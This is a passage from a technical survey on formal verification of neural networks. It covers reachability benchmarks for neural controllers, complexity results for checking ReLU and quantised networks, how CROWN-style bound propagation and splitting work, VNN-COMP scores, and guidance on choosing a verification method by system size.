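By default, CLIPPER computes a box around the states at each step and discards how they are related. If this is too loose, it expresses the bounds in terms of the starting state, which would keep the relation between x and u in the example above. Splitting the states at later steps also helps. With the same number of splits, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than doing all the splitting at the start.

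The developers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems with neural controllers from ARCH-COMP 2025, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. The table shows the eight problems whose property is true, with the time in seconds each tool took to prove it. A dash means the tool was inconclusive or could not handle the problem.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
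|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 (an oscillating cart) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | – |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | – | – |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

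OVERTVerify proved the same three properties as OvertPoly but took four and a half hours for the unicycle. CROWN-Reach proved only the attitude control property, in 2.4 seconds.

The developers report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved 8. Four of the 12 problems have a false property, and a tool counted as solving one of these if it computed a reachable set. The evidence that these properties are false came from sampled runs. CLIPPER proved only one more of the eight true properties than CORA, six compared with five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, probably because these systems rotate the set of states and CORA's shapes rotate with it, while CLIPPER's boxes are subject to the wrapping effect.

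These are the developers' own measurements, not official competition results. ARCH-COMP's systems move continuously, but for this comparison the developers approximated the motion with short straight steps, which can change a system's behavior. For example, a frictionless pendulum should keep swinging to the same height, but with these steps it swings a little higher each time. A proof for the stepped version therefore may not hold for the original system.

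## How system size and property type decide the choice

*Model checking deep neural networks* lists the property, the available tools and the size of the system as influences on which method to use, but gives no rule for choosing. Choosing is difficult partly because "size" can mean at least four things: the number of inputs, neurons, bits per value or time steps. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs but 300 hidden neurons, so it is small for one method and large for another.

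### Four kinds of size

An explicit check of a single pass runs the network on every allowed input. With d inputs of b bits each, this takes up to 2^(b·d) runs, so adding one input can increase the number of runs as much as adding a few bits to every input. Adding neurons makes each run longer but doesn't change the number of runs.

The difficulty of a bounded check depends much more on the size of the formula than on the number of allowed inputs. The formula contains one copy of the network per time step, and multiplying a b-bit value by a b-bit weight takes on the order of b² logic gates. Going from 16 to 32 bits therefore roughly quadruples the gates in each multiplication, and the solver's running time can grow much faster than the formula.

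| Method | What limits it most | What matters much less |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit enumeration | allowed inputs or reachable states | neurons |
| BDDs | neurons per layer | allowed inputs |
| Bounded search with a solver | neurons, bits and time steps together | allowed inputs |
| k-induction | copies of the network needed for the proof | length of the runs |
| Automaton learning | states of the learned automaton | neurons |
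| Exact probabilistic checking | reachable states | neurons |
| Statistical checking | required precision, length of the runs | reachable states |
| Enumerated cells or groups with symbolic sets | number of cells or groups | length of the runs |

The property can change these sizes. A robustness check covers only a small region of inputs, which helps enumeration and BDDs. Checking consistency or safety over time adds copies of the network to a solver's formula.

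### Why the worst case is hard

The basic question about a single forward pass is whether some allowed input leads to a forbidden output. For ReLU networks over the real numbers, this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any other problem in NP and that every violation has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.

Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof. The 2017 proof used the violating input as the certificate without showing that its real-valued coordinates can be written with a limited number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a certificate that states whether each ReLU is active. Fixing these states makes the network a linear function, so linear programming can find a violating input, if there is one, in polynomial time. Linear programs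 with short coefficients also have short solutions, so a violating input can serve as the certificate too.

The other half of the proof translates Boolean formulas into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a clause with three variables becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

This is 0 if all three variables are 0, and 1 otherwise. The sum over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. Because the inputs are real numbers, the construction must rule out values such as 0.5, and the 2017 version did not do this correctly. Katz and colleagues fixed it in a later version, and Sälzer and Lange give another fix.

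The ReLUs cause the difficulty. If their number is fixed, a program can try every combination of active and inactive neurons in polynomial time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that without any ReLUs, the problem is a single linear program. But Sälzer and Lange show that it is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Networks with uncertain weights, such as those on hardware whose values drift, are hard to check even without ReLUs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The polynomials arise because the unknown weights of one layer multiply those of the next.

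The number of inputs matters too. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane in the input space. Fifty such neurons have 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable combinations of states, but with five inputs at most 2,369,936 can occur, because 50 hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most that many regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that a deeper network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. It also proves, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of SAT, that trying all the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

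Having few inputs doesn't make a deep network easy. Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. The following function, which needs two neurons, helps to explain why:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

The tent map rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it k times produces a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight pieces. A controller that runs for k steps applies the same function repeatedly, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of steps even if the state is a single number.

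Checking quantised networks can be harder still, even though they have only finitely many possible inputs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that the problem is PSPACE-hard if a bit-vector formula describes the condition on the outputs, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The result relies on a compact notation. Declaring a 1,000,000-bit number takes only seven digits, so a short formula can involve numbers exponentially longer than the formula itself.

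When a network uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers, a violating input is short and a program can check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. This agrees with the NP-completeness result of Alsmann and colleagues for fixed precision. Henzinger and colleagues ask whether quantised networks are inherently harder to verify or existing tools are just less efficient, but their theorem does not settle this for common word lengths.

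### How dedicated verifiers check a single pass

Dedicated neural network verifiers mostly combine two techniques. Bound propagation computes limits on the output that hold for all allowed inputs, and branch and bound splits the problem when these limits are too loose. A function with one input and two neurons is enough to show both:

f(x) = ReLU(x + ½) − ReLU(x), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

Suppose the verifier has to prove that f(x) > −0.1. The true minimum is 0, so the property holds.

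The simplest method, interval bound propagation, bounds each neuron separately. The first ReLU is at least 0 and the second is at most 1, so f(x) ≥ −1. This bound is loose because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same x.

A method called CROWN keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1, as LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain. In the example this gives

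f(x) ≥ α(x + ½) − ½(x + 1)

The smallest value of the right-hand side is −1 for α = 0, −½ for α = 1 and −¼ for α = ½. The improved version, α-CROWN, searches for a good slope by gradient descent. The best slope here is ½, but the bound it gives, −¼, is still too low to prove the property.

The verifier therefore splits the problem at the second neuron. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are active and f(x) = ½. If x < 0, the second neuron outputs 0, so f(x) is at least 0. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

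In α,β-CROWN, the β stands for extra parameters that build the conditions of each split, such as x ≥ 0, into the bounds. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of the resulting subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. A network with n neurons can still produce 2ⁿ subproblems, but in a small region around an image, many neurons are either active or inactive throughout, and the verifier never has to split those.

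### Results of the verification competition

Developers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Each benchmark is a set of related problems, and the organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The main track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026, so the highest possible totals were 1,600 and 2,400.

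The following table shows scores from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). It leaves out the lower-ranked newcomers and SobolBox, which relies on sampling.

| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, 2026 |
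|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (98%) | 2,344.0 (98%) | 1 |
| vibecheck | did not take part | 2,278.6 (95%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (77%) | 1,813.6 (76%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (89%) | 1,725.5 (72%) | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1,149.5 (48%) | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1,055.5 (44%) | 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 (46%) | 489.3 (20%) | 58 |

α,β-CROWN had also won the four previous competitions, as its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The smallest networks had only about 100 parameters, while the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

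The runner-up, vibecheck, is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The other leading tools build on years of research. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error.

SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool, looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries bound propagation once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Simple attacks therefore find most of the violations, while most of the proofs probably depend on splitting or better bounds. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple took part in only 17 benchmarks and had 14 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples.

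Dedicated verifiers lead on single-pass robustness for several reasons. They only need to bound the output, whereas a BDD has to represent the network's behaviour exactly. Their calculations are mostly matrix operations, which graphics processors do quickly. They also work directly with layers and ReLUs, while a model checker for C has to recover this structure from loops and assignments.

### What dedicated verifiers leave out

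Most of these tools treat the network as a function of real numbers, which ignores rounding in the network's arithmetic, and their own calculations involve rounding too. LeCates and Wu acknowledge that Luna, like other leading verifiers, guarantees its bounds only up to floating-point errors. PyRAT is an exception, since its bounds allow for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

These errors affected the competition in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth for the violation. With the tolerance, CORA's incorrect answers rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, presumably because more counterexamples contradicted their proofs.

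Under a compromise the organisers adopted for 2026, a counterexample whose output misses the violation by up to 0.0001 still earns points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers compute the output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, so a borderline verdict may not hold for the program on a particular chip.

Behavior over time is another gap, although some benchmarks avoid it by using certificates from control engineering. In the benchmark *cersyve*, for example, one large network contains the controller, the equations of motion and a safety certificate, so the verifier only has to check a single time step. The verifier cannot find a certificate itself, so someone has to supply one.

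The standard question also covers only whether a violation exists, not how likely it is. NNV and its successor n2v can estimate probabilities from samples when a network is too large for their other methods, but they don't compute the risk over a sequence of random steps.

Consistency used to be difficult to express as well, because VNN-LIB 1.0, the competition's old format for properties, could not describe several copies of a network. Version 2.0 added this ability in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list two new ACAS Xu benchmarks that exist only in this version and whose names suggest that they concern monotonicity and network equivalence. Both belong to the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored highest on all six benchmarks.

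Model checkers can fill the other gaps by using a dedicated verifier. The model checker selects which steps or groups of states to examine, and the verifier checks the network's behavior in each case. whiRL gives Marabou several copies of a controller at once, while Vinzent and colleagues use Marabou to check whether the network can select a certain action in a certain group of states.

The second approach can involve thousands of short queries, so the verifier's startup time matters. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN had an overhead of 5.6 seconds, so restarting it for each of 10,000 queries would add almost 16 hours. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna in C++ so that other programs can call its bound propagation directly, which should avoid much of this delay. On problems from the 2025 competition, its bounds were at least as tight as those of the usual Python library, and it was faster overall.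 But the rounding errors of such an engine carry over into any proof that relies on it.

### Which family has checked which property

The following table gives examples of what each family of methods has checked. "None found" means that there is no example in the 12 surveyed works or the others discussed so far, though one may well exist elsewhere.

| Family | Robustness | Consistency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
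| Explicit | Naseer and colleagues (enumeration of noise values) | none found | Jia and Rinard (ACAS Xu with rounded inputs) |
| Symbolic | Zhang and colleagues (BDD4BNN), Naseer and colleagues (FANNet+) | none found | Sotoudeh and Thakur (controllers with two state variables) |
| Bounded | Sena and colleagues (ESBMC) | Manino and colleagues (single functions such as SoftSign) | Sena and colleagues (ACAS Xu), Eliyahu and colleagues (whiRL) |
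| On-the-fly | Khmelnitsky and colleagues (recurrent networks) | Tao and colleagues (network design only, no proof) | Mayr and colleagues (recurrent networks) |
| Probabilistic or statistical | Khmelnitsky and colleagues (final test on random words) | none found | Bacci and Parker, Gros and colleagues |
| Hybrid | none found | none found | Bak and Tran, Vinzent and colleagues |

The consistency column has the fewest entries. This is a little surprising for BDDs, since a BDD of the whole network can check consistency directly, as it did for the example network. But consistency usually concerns all inputs rather than a small region around one image, and BDD4BNN could only handle up to 36 unrestricted inputs. Most work on consistency has instead used dedicated verifiers and a doubled network.

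The rows of the table are less certain than they look because *Model checking deep neural networks*, the main source that sorts this literature by algorithm, is inconsistent. Its overview table lists BDD4BNN as bounded, but its text describes it as implicit. The overview table lists the BLTL work as on-the-fly, although the text discusses it under explicit checking, and lists the Racetrack work as explicit, although the text describes it as statistical. The paper's introduction to the algorithms includes probabilistic and hybrid checking, but neither has its own subsection.

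These contradictions are mostly a result of giving each method a single label. "Explicit" and "symbolic" describe how a method stores states, "bounded" describes how far it searches, "on-the-fly" describes when it builds the states, and "probabilistic" means that some steps are random. A method has an answer to each of these questions:

| Method | How it stores states | How far it searches | When it builds states | Random steps |
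|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD4BNN | as sets | to the last layer | block by block | no |
| BLTL tableau | one by one | to the last block | as needed | no |
| whiRL | as sets, in a formula | k steps | one more step at a time | no |
| COOL-MC | one by one | until no new states appear | as needed | yes |
| Bak and Tran | cells one by one, positions as sets | until no predecessors remain | as needed | no |
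| Racetrack sampling | only the current one | to the end of each run | as needed | yes |

Both labels for the BLTL work are therefore correct. BDD4BNN is symbolic, and it is bounded only in that a feed-forward network has a last layer. The survey defines bounded checking by its use of a solver, which BDD4BNN does not need.

The survey also suggests that bounded checking with SMT solvers may be better than other types of model checking, partly because it performs well on large models. The results from NeuroCodeBench 2.0 are evidence against this, since most of the tools solved none of its reinforcement-learning networks.

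### Four cases

For a controller with five inputs, such as ACAS Xu, the choice depends largely on whether the designers can round the inputs. If they can, few methods are better than enumeration, which can also check consistency by comparing neighbouring grid points. Each of the 860,672 points has at most one next-higher neighbour per input, so this takes at most 4.3 million comparisons.

If rounding the inputs is unacceptable, a dedicated verifier is the natural choice for checking properties of a single advisory. Checking properties of whole encounters between two aircraft requires a method that also models their motion, such as Bak and Tran's backward search.

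For a binarised image classifier with 784 pixels, enumeration is feasible for up to about three flipped pixels. With more flips, BDDs work well if the layers have at most about 50 neurons, and they also count the violations exactly. For wider layers, a SAT solver is a better choice, or a SAT-based counter if an estimate of the number of violations is enough.

Bound propagation suits these networks less well because the sign function jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. Two straight lines that enclose the function around zero must be at least 2 apart at that point, however narrow the input range. For a ReLU whose input lies between −w and w, the upper line is at most w/2 above the function, so halving the range halves this error. A verifier can therefore tighten its ReLU bounds gradually, but it has to determine whether each sign neuron outputs −1 or +1. VNN-COMP includes traffic-sign classifiers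 with sign functions and up to 1.7 million parameters, so some dedicated tools accept such networks.

For C code on an embedded chip, the choice depends first on the number of input bits. Four 8-bit inputs have about 4.3 billion combinations. At the speed Jia and Rinard measured for their small network, checking them all would take about half an hour on one processor core, but a fifth 8-bit input would raise this to almost six days. With more inputs, a bounded model checker can analyse the actual arithmetic, but so far only for small networks.

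A larger network may need two proofs. Suppose a dedicated verifier proves that, in real arithmetic, the correct class always scores at least 0.1 higher than any other. If a separate analysis shows that rounding changes each score by less than 0.05, the C code must also pick the correct class. This approach doesn't help with properties such as the monotonicity of SoftSign, where the exact function leaves no margin for rounding error.

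For a policy in a random environment, the number of reachable states matters more than the number of neurons. A network that takes a millisecond per decision can process a million states in about 17 minutes, and COOL-MC can then compute the exact probability of a violation. A language model that takes a second per decision would need more than 11 days to process the same states.

Sampling is the alternative when there are too many states for an exact calculation. Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, or up to 368,900 decisions if each run has 20 steps. At one second per decision, that is about four days. If the environment has fewer reachable states than the number of decisions sampling would need, the exact calculation may be quicker as well as more informative. It is also the better choice if other agents' actions have no known probabilities.
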